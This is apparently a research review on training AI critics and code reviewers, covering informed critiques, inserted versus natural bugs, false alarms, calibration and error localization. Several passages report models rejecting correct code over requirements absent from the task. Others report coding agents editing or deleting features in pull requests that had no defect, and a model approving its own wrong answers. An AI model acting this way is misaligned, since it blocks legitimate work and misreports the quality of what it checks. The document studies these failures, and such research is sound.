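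Adding expressions of doubt to informed critiques can help, but not reliably. When Kim and colleagues interrupted failed attempts with a remark such as "Wait, is that correct?", the models recovered about 15% of them. Training on 800 responses full of such remarks raised some models' AIME24 scores by a factor of up to 2.6 and considerably lowered others'. The models that benefited were those that already assigned a reasonable probability to words such as "wait" in those places.

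### Why the same method worked in chemistry

SDPO's developers had reported good results, and in chemistry it raised scores faster than GRPO while making responses much shorter. Kim's team attributes this to how narrow the task was. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, and the test questions are of the same types. The mathematics training set has 14,000 different problems, and the test problems came from elsewhere.

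They tested this explanation by training on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO learned the training set quickly and shortened responses by up to a factor of eight. With 512, it began to fall behind GRPO. The fewer problems SDPO trained on, the worse it did on new ones.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the chemistry result in October and then tested the trained model on other subjects. SDPO raised chemistry accuracy from 41.3% to 77.7%, compared with 68.9% for GRPO. But average accuracy in biology, materials science, physics and tool use fell by 16.6 points with SDPO and rose by 1.6 with GRPO. In programming, SDPO's reported gains came from tests that reused the training problems. On new problems, SDPO lowered the scores of three models by 0.5 to 9.9 points, while GRPO raised all three.

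A critic that looks for one kind of mistake, such as misquoted table entries, is closer to the chemistry case, so confident critiques written with knowledge of the error may be good training data for it. Code review is closer to the mathematics case because bugs vary a lot and new kinds keep appearing.

Adhinarta and colleagues also examined a related method, OPSD, in which the teacher reasons at length and the student answers directly. Averaged over three competitions, Qwen3-8B's score without long reasoning rose from 19.3% to 33.1% when the teacher saw the right solution, to 33.2% when it saw the solution to a different problem, and to 44.6% when it saw no solution. Seeing a solution limited the gain, but it hardly mattered whether it was the right one, because the student mainly learned to reason at length. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) presents a similar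 view and calls such teachers "thinking switches" in its subtitle.

This weakens the on-policy results as evidence about foreknowledge, but it has less bearing on the experiment with 800 guided responses, where the informed model wrote the text that the student copied. A teacher that only assigns probabilities to someone else's words may make little use of the solution. In tests by Maniparambil and colleagues, such a teacher barely reacted where the student went wrong, and it couldn't reliably tell correct attempts from incorrect ones at the same problem. Training on informed critiques is closer to copying the guided responses.

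### From solving problems to criticizing answers

Applying these studies' results to critics is an inference, because the models all learned to solve problems rather than criticize someone else's answer, and the studies didn't measure false alarms or how well a model locates errors.

Solving a problem and critiquing an answer differ in ways that could make the effect smaller or larger. A solver that takes a wrong step builds everything afterwards on it, and may need to doubt that step to recover. A critic reads a finished answer and can move on to the next line after misjudging one, which suggests that it needs doubt less. But a critic, unlike a solver, should also include its doubts in its report, because the reader has to decide how far to trust it.

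Models can also doubt too much. Kim and colleagues found that when reasoning models questioned a step without any visible sign of trouble, the reasoning was wrong in only 24.4% of cases on average. A solver that rechecks its work at each such doubt wastes some computing time, but a critic that reported every one would raise about three false alarms for each real error.

### Reasoning before the critique

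A critic that reasons privately before it reports can keep most of its doubts out of the critique. Private reasoning may also narrow the imitation gap, because the tests the critic runs while reasoning change the odds it starts the critique with.

Take the three suspect lines again. Suppose that the critic can first run a test that reliably shows whether the first line is faulty. Half of the time it is, and the critic then names it correctly. Otherwise, the odds on the remaining two lines become 0.6 and 0.4. A critic that picks the likeliest line is now right with probability

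$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$$

compared with 0.5 before the test. One that samples in proportion to the odds is right with probability 0.76, up from 0.38. With enough tests, the critic would know nearly as much as the informed writer, and a flat statement would be justified. In Ortega and colleagues' terms, the hidden fact would no longer be hidden.

Whether this works depends on who writes the reasoning that the critic learns from. If a model with a reference solution writes it, the reasoning may be as direct as the guided responses in Kim's experiment, and copying it would teach the critic to write what looks like a search without actually searching. A critic that writes its own reasoning and is rewarded for correct critiques avoids this, because it has to find errors without seeing the answer. Even then, the final critique may sound too sure unless the reward also depends on stated confidence,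 and the critic may still name a suspected error early in its reasoning and spend the rest defending that choice.

Several recent methods try to use the teacher's knowledge without teaching the student to copy the teacher's manner. In work with simulated agents, Mammadov and colleagues restrict the teacher during training to information that the student can also recover from its own view. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) describes a method that rewrites expert human solutions as reasoning natural to the model before the model learns from them. Maniparambil and colleagues describe a method that compares a teacher that sees a correct attempt with one that sees a wrong attempt, so that the effects of seeing any attempt at all cancel out.

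Maniparambil and colleagues propose restoring the teacher's expressions of doubt by giving it a critique instead of the reference solution. The critic sees the solution, quotes the student's faulty sentences and explains what is wrong with them. On logic puzzles, the teacher's first choice of word was a term such as "Wait" or "But" at 23.9% of positions just after an error, up from 4.9%. The figure after sound sentences was 7.7%. The quotations mainly affected where the teacher reacted, and the explanations mainly affected how it reacted. In a small training run, this method gave better results on new kinds of problem than either GRPO or a teacher that saw the reference solution.

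In this arrangement, a critic that knows the answer encourages the student to doubt its work where it has actually gone wrong. The study used the arrangement to train solvers, and every critique came from a critic that could see the reference answer. A developer could try the same thing with a critic's private reasoning, by having a writer who knows the error point out where the critic began looking for it in the wrong place.

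## Whether skill on inserted errors carries over to natural ones

A critic trained on inserted errors may do badly on real work even if nobody's foreknowledge has affected it, because it may have learned to find the kinds of mistake that people and programs insert. Older bug detectors offer a way to check this. They learned only from labels that marked a function as faulty or correct and pointed to the wrong token, so their training included no written explanations that foreknowledge could have distorted.

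### A bug detector and three test sets

The clearest case predates current models. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained classifiers to find small bugs in Python functions, such as a wrong variable or operator. They started from CuBERT, an early language model for code, and trained it on correct functions and an equal number of copies, each with a randomly inserted bug.

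They then tested the classifier for wrong variables on three sets of functions. The classifier was nearly perfect on the first set, which they had built the same way as the training data. In the second set, real bugs from GitHub replaced the inserted ones, and precision fell by 7 points and recall by 56. For the third set, they added a large amount of correct code, as in a real project, and precision fell to 3%.

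Only the bugs changed between the first two sets, so the classifier presumably raised about as many false alarms on both. Precision fell because it made fewer correct reports. The harm from artificial errors was therefore mostly that the classifier missed real bugs. The collapse on the third set was instead due to the prevalence of bugs.

He and colleagues reduced both problems by training in two phases. The first phase used about 150,000 correct functions and their altered copies, as before. The second used a few hundred real bugs from the history of open-source projects, mixed with a realistic amount of correct code. For wrong-variable bugs, the second phase used 626 real bugs and 118,888 correct functions.

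They also ran a version in which the second phase kept the same amount of correct code but replaced the real bugs with inserted ones. This separates the effect of prevalence from the effect of artificial errors. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall on real code.

| Training | Wrong variables found (of 336) | False alarms (61,539 correct functions) | Wrong operators found (of 491) | False alarms (41,303 correct functions) |
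|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs, half of functions correct | 119 | 3,350 | 241 | 2,246 |
| Then inserted bugs in mostly correct code | 21 | 38 | 29 | 79 |
| Then real bugs in mostly correct code | 46 | 25 | 216 | 197 |

Adding correct code removed nearly all the false alarms, but it also made the classifiers less likely to report anything. When real bugs were used in the second phase, the classifiers found much of what they had missed, especially wrong operators, where the number found rose from 29 to 216. False alarms fell slightly for one type of bug and more than doubled for the other. In this experiment, the prevalence of bugs mainly determined how often the classifiers raised false alarms, and the source of the bugs mainly determined how many real ones they found.

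Inserted bugs were still useful. Without the first phase, the classifier for wrong variables labelled every test function as correct, because a few hundred real bugs were too few to learn from. Training on all the data in a single phase also worked poorly, because the inserted bugs greatly outnumbered the real ones.

Training on real bugs also introduces biases. The team ran the finished wrong-operator classifier on new projects and inspected 100 of its warnings. Of these, 80 concerned code quality and only 6 were bugs. Most warnings were about comparisons such as `== None`, which Python programmers discourage but which rarely cause trouble. The classifier had learned to flag them because people had often fixed them in the projects it was trained on.

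### Teaching models to catch their own mistakes

If inserted errors fail because they look unlike natural ones, more realistic insertions should solve the problem. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They tried to teach models to notice and repair mistakes while writing out step-by-step solutions to four-digit multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles.

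In the training data, 80% of the solutions were correct and the rest had one to four inserted errors. One such error changed the result of 9872 + 86380 from 96252 to 106252. Each error was followed by the fixed phrase "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to produce the phrase and the correction, but training did not reward them for producing the error.

To make the inserted errors realistic, the team studied the mistakes that models made after training on correct solutions only, and designed the multiplication errors to match. To check the match, they collected 100 natural errors from each of three models and drew 10,000 candidate errors from the inserter at each point. The inserter produced the exact natural error at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for Gemma 3 and 96.0% for Llama 3.2.

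In a test of recognition, the trained model had to continue solutions that were cut off immediately after an error. Qwen2.5 recognized the error in 94% of Sudoku solutions when it was inserted, but in 8% when it was a natural error from a sibling model trained only on correct solutions. Gemma's rate on multiplication fell from 83% for inserted errors to 20% for natural ones.

Qwen2.5 on multiplication was the exception, with recognition falling only from 100% to 78%. Even there, the share of errors it then corrected dropped from 99% to 40%, and in a quarter of the failures it repeated the original mistake. Accuracy on whole multiplication problems improved by less than five points for every model. On Sudoku, accuracy improved by about ten points for two of the three models and not at all for Gemma.

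Recognition fell sharply even though the inserter had covered nearly all the natural errors. Wu and colleagues argue that natural errors depend on context, which matching the wrong steps doesn't capture. An inserter can put an error in a step the model would otherwise have got right. But a natural error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong, so repeating the calculation may give the same wrong result. This would also explain why Qwen2.5 sometimes announced a mistake and then repeated it.

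This problem might affect a critic less, since it usually reviews work it didn't write. A critic would still be at risk if it came from the same family as the model under review and had difficulty with the same steps. The experiment also used small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Coverage was measured only for multiplication, so the worst result, on Sudoku, may be partly due to a poorer match between inserted and natural errors.

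The training method may matter too. *Pigeonholing* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train models to answer correctly after their context had been filled with synthetic errors. When the errors appeared as the assistant's earlier answers, this training raised accuracy by 43% relative to ordinary reinforcement learning, and the gains carried over to new sets of questions. The models were rewarded for reaching the right answer and did not have to copy a fixed phrase. However, the baseline was trained without errors, so the comparison doesn't show whether natural errors would have worked better.

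### Why an inserted error can be easier to recognize

Inserted errors usually come one at a time. Shi and colleagues put a single error into each chain of reasoning, just as He and colleagues put a single bug into each function. Such data doesn't train a critic to keep looking after it finds an error.

Inserted errors also tend to be local, because the easiest way to make a faulty answer is to change a few words of a correct one. A natural error may instead be an omission. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Pytest, a Python testing tool, that made it detect virtual environments by looking for a standard marker file. The change passed review, but environments made with conda, a popular package manager, don't contain the file. No single line was wrong, and the problem surfaced 23 days later.

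An inserted error may also clash with the work around it. In `last_k_mean`, the planted `len(xs)` is in a function whose name and other code fit the correct answer. A programmer who misread the task as asking for the last *k* items' contribution to the mean of the whole list would also divide by `len(xs)`, but they might name the function `tail_contribution` and write a comment explaining the division. A critic could find the planted bug by looking for the part that doesn't match the rest, but to find the programmer's mistake it would have to compare the function with the task.

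Finally, the inserter chooses the error, usually with some idea of what counts as subtle. In one method from *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent was told to insert bugs that would be hard to diagnose. The instructions suggested hidden changes to shared objects, among other things, and most of the resulting bugs involved shared data, copied data or faulty record-keeping. The repeated inner list in the CriticGPT data is a bug of the same kind. Such preferences may help explain why CriticGPT learned to omit types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

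Models can also insert errors badly. When Wu and colleagues asked language models to write the errors, the models often included text acknowledging the mistake, or made an implausible one. For some of the data sets in *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues had experts review the model-inserted flaws and improve or rewrite some of them.

More recent inserters can produce convincing individual bugs. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WitnessGym*, had coding agents insert bugs into real Java projects, then matched 700 of the changes with historical bugs of similar size from the same projects. Two models, asked to pick the more realistic change in each pair, chose the historical bug 51.6% and 52.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the team added conspicuous artifacts to some of the inserted changes, the same models chose correctly 92% and 84.5% of the time, so they could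 notice obvious signs of insertion.

This shows that inserted bugs don't have to look artificial. But the matching removed any difference in size. The judges also saw only the changed code, so a critic trained on these bugs might still benefit from clashes between them and the surrounding code. Qi and colleagues used only ten types of bug, and a critic trained on convincing examples of those could still miss other types.

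### Bugs that arise while an agent builds software

Sonwane and colleagues compared bugs they asked an agent to insert with bugs the same agent made by accident. To collect the accidental bugs, they asked the agent to add features to existing projects without breaking anything, and kept the result whenever a new feature caused an existing test to fail. They compared both kinds with SWE-smith, an earlier collection of deliberately inserted bugs.

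The accidental bugs were spread more evenly across types, closer to the distribution of bugs from human programmers. They were also harder for strong models to repair. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41.4% of them, compared with 54.6% of the agent's deliberate bugs and 65.9% of the SWE-smith bugs. GPT-5's results followed the same order, but GPT-4o fixed more of the accidental bugs (18.5%) than of the agent's deliberate ones (13.4%).

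The changes that caused accidental bugs were unrealistically large. They touched 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 or 1.3 for deliberate bugs and 1.2 for the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair. They were also about eleven times as long in tokens as the changes for real bugs. Some of the extra difficulty of accidental bugs may come from having more code to read.

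The effect on training was small. The team first trained Qwen3-32B on a common set of successful repairs, and it then solved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified. Further training on 1,200 repairs of accidental bugs raised this to 51.9%, while the same number of repairs of the agent's deliberate bugs left it at 49.9%. Repairs of SWE-smith bugs gave 50.5%. Each figure is an average of three runs on 500 problems, so two points is about ten problems. For the smaller Qwen3-14B, training on repairs of accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, although reinforcement learning on the accidental bugs raised it to 42.2%.

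*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes another way to get less deliberate errors. One agent inserts a bug and another tries to repair it. When the repair fails, the resulting code becomes a new training problem. The second agent was trying to write correct code, so the new error arises naturally, even though the process began with an inserted bug.

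Both methods trained agents to repair bugs whose symptoms they already knew, whereas a critic has to decide whether anything is wrong. Because a critic has no failing test to guide it, variety in the training errors may matter more for critics, but neither study examined this.

### Current reviewers on both kinds of bug

The closest comparison for current reviewers comes from hardware design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell if code in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, met its specification. For 42 designs, it included a correct version, a version with a bug that a language model made while trying to write the design, and a version with a small inserted change, such as a swapped operator.

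The reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 inserted ones (1.8%). Ten of the twelve models followed this pattern. Mahmud suggests that an inserted change affects one visible token, whereas a model's own bug is part of code generated to look right. Both rates were low, so skill on inserted bugs mostly carried over, though the designs were small, with at most 134 lines. A test using only inserted bugs would still have underestimated the reviewers' miss rate by a factor of three.

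The same models rejected about a fifth of the correct designs in both conditions, which is unsurprising because the correct code was the same in both. The experiment compared two kinds of test error and did not train any reviewers, so it can't show whether training on inserted errors causes false alarms.

Current coding agents favour local errors when they search whole projects. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compared the agents' findings with 2,457 bugs that maintainers had fixed in 20 projects over 18 months. Local faults such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing case for a supported format, made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes.

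Training on inserted errors could produce this pattern, but so could the different ways agents and maintainers find bugs. An agent can establish that a comparison is wrong by reading it, while maintainers often learn about missing cases when something fails in use. A panel of models also confirmed as real 84% of the sampled agent findings that matched no maintainer's fix, so maintainers' fixes are a selective record of the natural errors in a project.

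### When inserted errors are harder

The best defence of inserted errors is that natural ones can be too easy. In the CriticGPT study, the natural bugs, which people had already caught, were milder and easier to spot than the inserted ones. Training a critic only on those natural bugs would have given it little practice with difficult cases.

The difficulty of natural errors depends on who has already looked for them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that the best review agent, using Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging a change, but 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. A collection of errors that reviewers missed is therefore a harder source of natural examples than CriticGPT's.

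Patel and colleagues built such a collection from 212 software changes whose defects survived review and were repaired a median of 88 days later. When eleven models attempted the original tasks, they completed them and avoided the defect in only 14.8% of cases on average. When told about the defect, they reached an average resolve rate of 91.2%. The models were writing code, not reviewing it, but the difference shows how much easier a natural defect is to deal with once someone has pointed it out. A writer who has been told about these defects could probably explain many of them well, even if few reviewers would find them.

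Inserted errors also have more reliable labels. When Paina's team checked 100 of the maintainers' bugs by hand, they rejected 12, for example because the code was not actually faulty. Mahmud at first found that most models missed 30 to 50% of the bugs from one code generator. But all these apparent misses came from three logically correct designs that had failed their tests because of simulated timing delays. Someone who inserts an error and confirms that a test now fails is less likely to make such mistakes.

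But making inserted bugs harder to detect isn't enough to make a skill carry over. He et al. also tried BugLab, a system in which one model learns which bugs to insert while another learns to detect them. A detector trained on BugLab's bugs flagged 51% of real wrong-variable bugs, compared with 36% for one trained on randomly inserted bugs. But with either kind of training, the detector flagged and correctly located between 15% and 16% of the real bugs, and its precision was around 1%.

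### How far this accounts for the effect of foreknowledge

Training on artificial errors can make a detector worse even when no critiques are involved. He and colleagues trained their bug detectors without critiques, and the detectors did better when the second phase of training used real bugs than when it used inserted ones at the same prevalence. A developer whose critic misses natural errors therefore can't assume that the writers' foreknowledge is the cause.

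Wu and colleagues' result is harder to interpret, because the training text was written with full knowledge of the errors. The phrase "Ah! I made a mistake" immediately followed each inserted error, with no doubt or calculation leading up to it. The same trained models were tested on both kinds of error, so the difference in recognition must come from the errors and their context. But a model that had learned to check a step before judging it might have recognized more of the natural errors. The experiment didn't include such a model, so it can't show how much the training text contributed to the failure.

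In the *BugPilot* comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the repair records that the smaller models learned from. It had a description of each bug's symptoms but did not know how the bug had been made, so its foreknowledge was similar for deliberate and accidental bugs. The records still differed because different bugs call for different searches and repairs, so the comparison changed both the bugs and the text that the smaller models copied.

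In the reverse case, Kim and colleagues' models got worse after copying solutions written with the answer in view, although nobody had inserted any errors. So artificial errors and informed text can each do harm without the other. However, the experiments with artificial errors mostly measured misses, while the main worry about foreknowledge is that a critic will report too much and sound too sure. Over-reporting can also arise without informed critiques. He and colleagues' first detector used none and raised 3,350 false alarms, nearly all of which disappeared once the training data contained enough correct code.

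## False alarms and misplaced confidence about where the error is

A critic that writes "The function divides by `len(xs)`" is claiming that the answer contains an error and that the error is in this line. Either claim can be wrong. How readily a critic claims there is an error depends heavily on how many of its training answers were faulty, regardless of who wrote the critiques. Where it places the error depends more on what those writers knew and on whether the error has a definite location.

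### The share of faulty answers

Take again a critic that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of clean answers. If *π* is the prevalence of errors, *r* the share of faulty answers it flags and *f* the share of clean ones, its precision is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty answers and 10% of clean ones. When half the answers are faulty, its precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually faulty, is 0.40 / 0.45, or 0.89. When 5% are faulty, precision falls to 0.040 / 0.135, or 0.30, because the critic reads 19 clean answers for every faulty one. He and colleagues' bug detector fell to 3% precision in realistic code for the same reason.

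Stated confidence goes wrong in the same way. Suppose that a critic learned to be calibrated at prevalence *π* and now works at prevalence *π′*. Its confidence *p* should become *p′*, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A confidence of 0.9 that an answer is faulty means odds of 9 to 1. If the share of faulty answers falls from 50% in training to 5%, those odds shrink by a factor of 19 to 0.47 to 1, or a confidence of about 0.32. To reach 0.9 at the new prevalence, the critic would need evidence strong enough to give a confidence of 0.994 in training.

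This correction assumes that only the mix has changed. If real errors are subtler than the ones in training, even 0.32 may be too high. To apply the correction, a developer needs a fair estimate of how common errors are in the work to be reviewed, and a critic that gives its confidence as a number.

Frequent false alarms don't show that the writers of the training data knew about the errors in advance, because critiques written blind can cause them too. If blind reviewers examine 1,000 functions, half of them faulty, and judge every one correctly, a model that copies their critiques still learns that half of all functions have errors. When the code gives little evidence either way, the model will start from a 50% chance of an error, which is far too high for work in which one function in twenty is faulty.

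### How often models reject correct work

Most of the recent measurements are of general-purpose models prompted to act as reviewers. These measurements can't show how training on critique data affects a critic, but they show how common false alarms are.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy implementation, and asked whether the code met the requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26.2% of the correct implementations in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and 58.5% in MBPP, a similar set. When it also had to explain each rejection and fix the code, these figures rose to 36.0% and 62.3%, while the share of HumanEval bugs it missed fell from 2.4% to 0.6%. The same added request raised the share of correct HumanEval code rejected by GPT-4o, an older model, from 26.2% to 73.2%.

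The prompt asked for the verdict first, so the written explanation can't have influenced it. Apparently, just being asked for an explanation and a fix made most of the models more likely to reject code. But one open model, Mistral Small 3.1, rejected correct code less often when asked only for an explanation.

Jin and Chen also categorized the models' reasons for 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half were alleged logic errors, often without a counterexample. Another 14% were alleged violations of requirements that weren't in the task, similar to CriticGPT's objection that a function opened files only for reading. Some rejections may be defensible, because a short task description can leave open details that the reference implementation handles in one specific way.

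False alarms also occur when models check proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested three prompts on expert-graded proofs of olympiad problems. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% because it pushed the model towards rejecting correct proofs. The team suggests that a step can look unjustified on its own even though the structure of the whole proof justifies it.

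They then searched for prompts that would help an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, find the actual errors in 140 faulty proofs. Twelve prompts together found all but three of the errors. But individual prompts flagged up to 37.3% of correct proofs, and the strictest one found only 108 of the errors. The team got better verdicts by running twelve checks with a mix of strict and general prompts and accepting a proof if it passed at least eight checks.

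Coding agents can also act on errors that aren't there. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, asked agents to review pull requests and fix any problems the requests introduced. Five of the requests contained no defect, and each agent reviewed each of these five times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited the code every time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 64% of runs. Claude Fable 5.1 edited it in 80% of runs and deleted the new feature in the rest. Five requests are a small sample, some of the edits may have been harmless, and Wynter's company sells a competing checker.

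### Calibration is a separate matter

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) measured both false alarms and calibration by asking twelve models whether bibliography entries were real. They measured calibration as the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it was right. They consider a gap below 0.05 excellent and one above 0.2 unreliable. The last column below is calculated from the first two for a conference where 2% of citations are fabricated.

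| Model | Fabricated entries caught | Real entries flagged | Calibration gap | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 0.297 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 0.052 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 0.041 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 0.202 | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 0.190 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.316 | 3% |

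Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the fewest false alarms but was one of the worst calibrated, so caution in a critic doesn't guarantee accurate confidence. Sonnet was well calibrated on this test, but that calibration would not carry over to a real conference, because more than half of the test entries were fabricated. If entries flagged with 90% confidence were fabricated 90% of the time on this test, correcting the odds for a 2% prevalence would lower that rate to about 10% to 13%.

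Familiarity also affected the rate of false alarms. Most of the models flagged far more real entries on papers published after their training data ended, and GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. Something similar may happen with code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* found in 2025 that models systematically underrated the correctness of human-written code, perhaps because it looks less natural to them than model-written code.

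Models can also make the opposite mistake and approve wrong answers, especially their own. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Google's Gemma confirmed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. This bias towards approval was weaker when it checked answers it had not written. Training such a model on faulty answers may at first correct a real weakness, but a test on faulty answers alone wouldn't show when the model had started to reject too many correct ones.

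### When the prompt says that there is an error

Shi and colleagues couldn't count false alarms when they told models that there was an error. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) were able to count them in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* because they gave eight models both 435 C and C++ functions with a known security flaw and 435 harmless counterparts. They changed only the text around the code.

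Asking the models to identify violations of secure coding guidelines, rather than giving them a neutral request, raised the share of flawed functions they flagged by 16 percentage points on average. When a label from an earlier automated analysis was "vulnerable" rather than "safe", Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 points more of the flawed functions and 32 points more of the harmless ones. The "vulnerable" label had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2, lowering the share of flawed functions it flagged by 9 points relative to the neutral request.

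Across 48 combinations of model and wording, the false alarm rate rose by 0.99 points for every point that recall rose. Shahriar and colleagues compare the wording to a volume knob because it changed how much the models flagged but hardly changed how well they told flawed code from harmless code.

The models were poor at this task, which limits what we can conclude from the result. Their precision stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 on a set where half the functions were flawed, about what random flagging would give. If a reviewer can barely tell flawed functions from sound ones, anything that makes it flag more will raise the rates of true and false reports together. A more capable critic might gain more true reports than false ones from the same prompt.

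The wording also affected what the models reported. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 had passed a flawed function under two other wordings but flagged it when told that a principal security engineer had written it. Scoring only the verdicts would count all nine as correct, but GPT-5.2 named the real flaw in only two and was clearly wrong in five. One function could crash because it never checked for duplicate names, but GPT-5.2 warned of a pointer problem that didn't exist.

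Training a critic almost entirely on faulty answers may work like a permanent version of such a prompt, making the critic treat every answer as if someone had already found fault with it. None of these experiments trained a critic, so this is a conjecture. CriticGPT's search procedure had a comparable effect by design, since it forced every critique to begin by quoting a passage.

### Scoring the location

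The usual way to score localization in mathematics is to ask for the first faulty step. Later steps are harder to judge. If the third step gives *x* = 2 instead of 3, the fourth may apply valid algebra to the wrong number, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the fourth is also wrong.

The best-known test of this kind comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*. It contains 3,400 solutions by language models, mostly to competition problems, and asks for the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. The score is

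$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

where *a*ₑ is the share of faulty solutions in which the critic names the right step and *a*꜀ the share of correct solutions it accepts. A critic that locates 80% of the errors but accepts only 20% of the correct solutions scores 0.32, so it can't do well by flagging everything. Because the score treats the two shares separately, it doesn't depend on how many solutions are faulty. For the same reason, it doesn't tell a developer what precision to expect in use.

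In late 2024, GPT-4o averaged 61.9 out of 100 on the test, and OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, averaged 87.9. Researchers still use the test for small models that score each step of a solution. In a comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the strongest model was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on a large number of additional labels for individual steps. A model trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly.

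The ProcessBench labels also depend on foreknowledge. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. The annotators still often disagreed. The team kept a solution only if three annotators out of at most five gave the same answer, and discarded about 30%. Among the solutions kept for the hardest problems, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the correct ones but only 47.8% of the faulty ones. ProcessBench scores therefore measure how well critics find errors whose location is unusually clear, at least to someone who has seen a reference solution.

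Identifying the right step doesn't prove that a critic understands the error. Tang and colleagues describe a critic that correctly picked out the second step of a problem about handshakes, but whose correction gave 22 instead of 12. They therefore also required the correction to lead to the right answer. This helps guard against lucky guesses, though it gives no credit to a critic that can see a step is wrong but can't solve the problem.

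Scores are much lower on larger pieces of work:

- In *CatchBench* (2026), which asks where a failed run by an AI agent went wrong, the first choice was right in 45% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 42% for Claude Opus 4.8. Random guessing would be right in about 12%.
- In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro searched whole code repositories for the files containing a security flaw, with a precision of 0.19 and a recall of 0.15. Some other systems did somewhat better.
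- Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, tested review agents on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. The best ones, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, reported about a third of the bugs.

Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what critics can do now. They still suggest that a critic will often have to report an error before it can be sure where the error is.

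### One confident claim or three honest ones

A critic that has narrowed an error down to three lines, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, can blame the first line with certainty or report all three probabilities. We can compare these answers using the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The score adds up the squared differences between each line's stated probability and the truth (1 if the line is faulty, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

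A flat claim gives the first line a probability of 1 and the others 0. It scores 0 if the first line is faulty. If another line is faulty, it scores 1 for the false accusation and 1 for the line it missed, a total of 2. Its expected score is

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.0$$

The honest spread scores 0.38, 0.78 or 0.98, depending on which line is faulty, so its expected score is

$$0.5 \times 0.38 + 0.3 \times 0.78 + 0.2 \times 0.98 = 0.62$$

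Even a critic that knew nothing about the three lines and gave each a probability of one third would score 0.67, better than the flat claim. A critic that makes flat claims but picks the line at random according to the odds, as the best imitator of informed critiques does, is worse than both, with an expected score of 1.24.

If a critique lists two lines that might contain the error, a reader who checks the first and finds it correct can move on to the second. But if the critique flatly names one line and that line is correct, the reader doesn't know whether the error is somewhere else or doesn't exist.

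Uncertainty about whether an answer contains an error also compounds uncertainty about where the error is. If the probability that the answer contains an error is 0.32, and the error is in the first line in half of those cases, then a claim that the first line is wrong is right with probability 0.16. A critique written in the style of someone who inserted the error, and so knew both facts for certain, does not convey this uncertainty.

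### Errors without a single place

Some errors have no single correct location, although the discussion so far has assumed one that the critic may or may not know. To handle `k=0` in `last_k_mean`, the programmer could add a check at the top of the function, change the return line or forbid the call elsewhere in the program. Which of these places is "wrong" depends on how the task should have been specified.

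Real bugs are often like this. *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?* notes that developers in one experiment fixed the same bug in different places. Test sets tend to omit such cases. Pereira and colleagues kept only bugs that they could trace to exactly one pull request and that a model judged visible in the code change. These filters reduced 2,294 candidates to 584. A critic can score well on the remaining bugs and still blame one line for a conflict between two files.

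Inserted errors nearly always have a definite location, so training on them could teach a critic that every problem has one. This would add to any overconfidence about which line is wrong. When two parts of a program conflict, a more accurate critique would name both and explain why they don't fit together.

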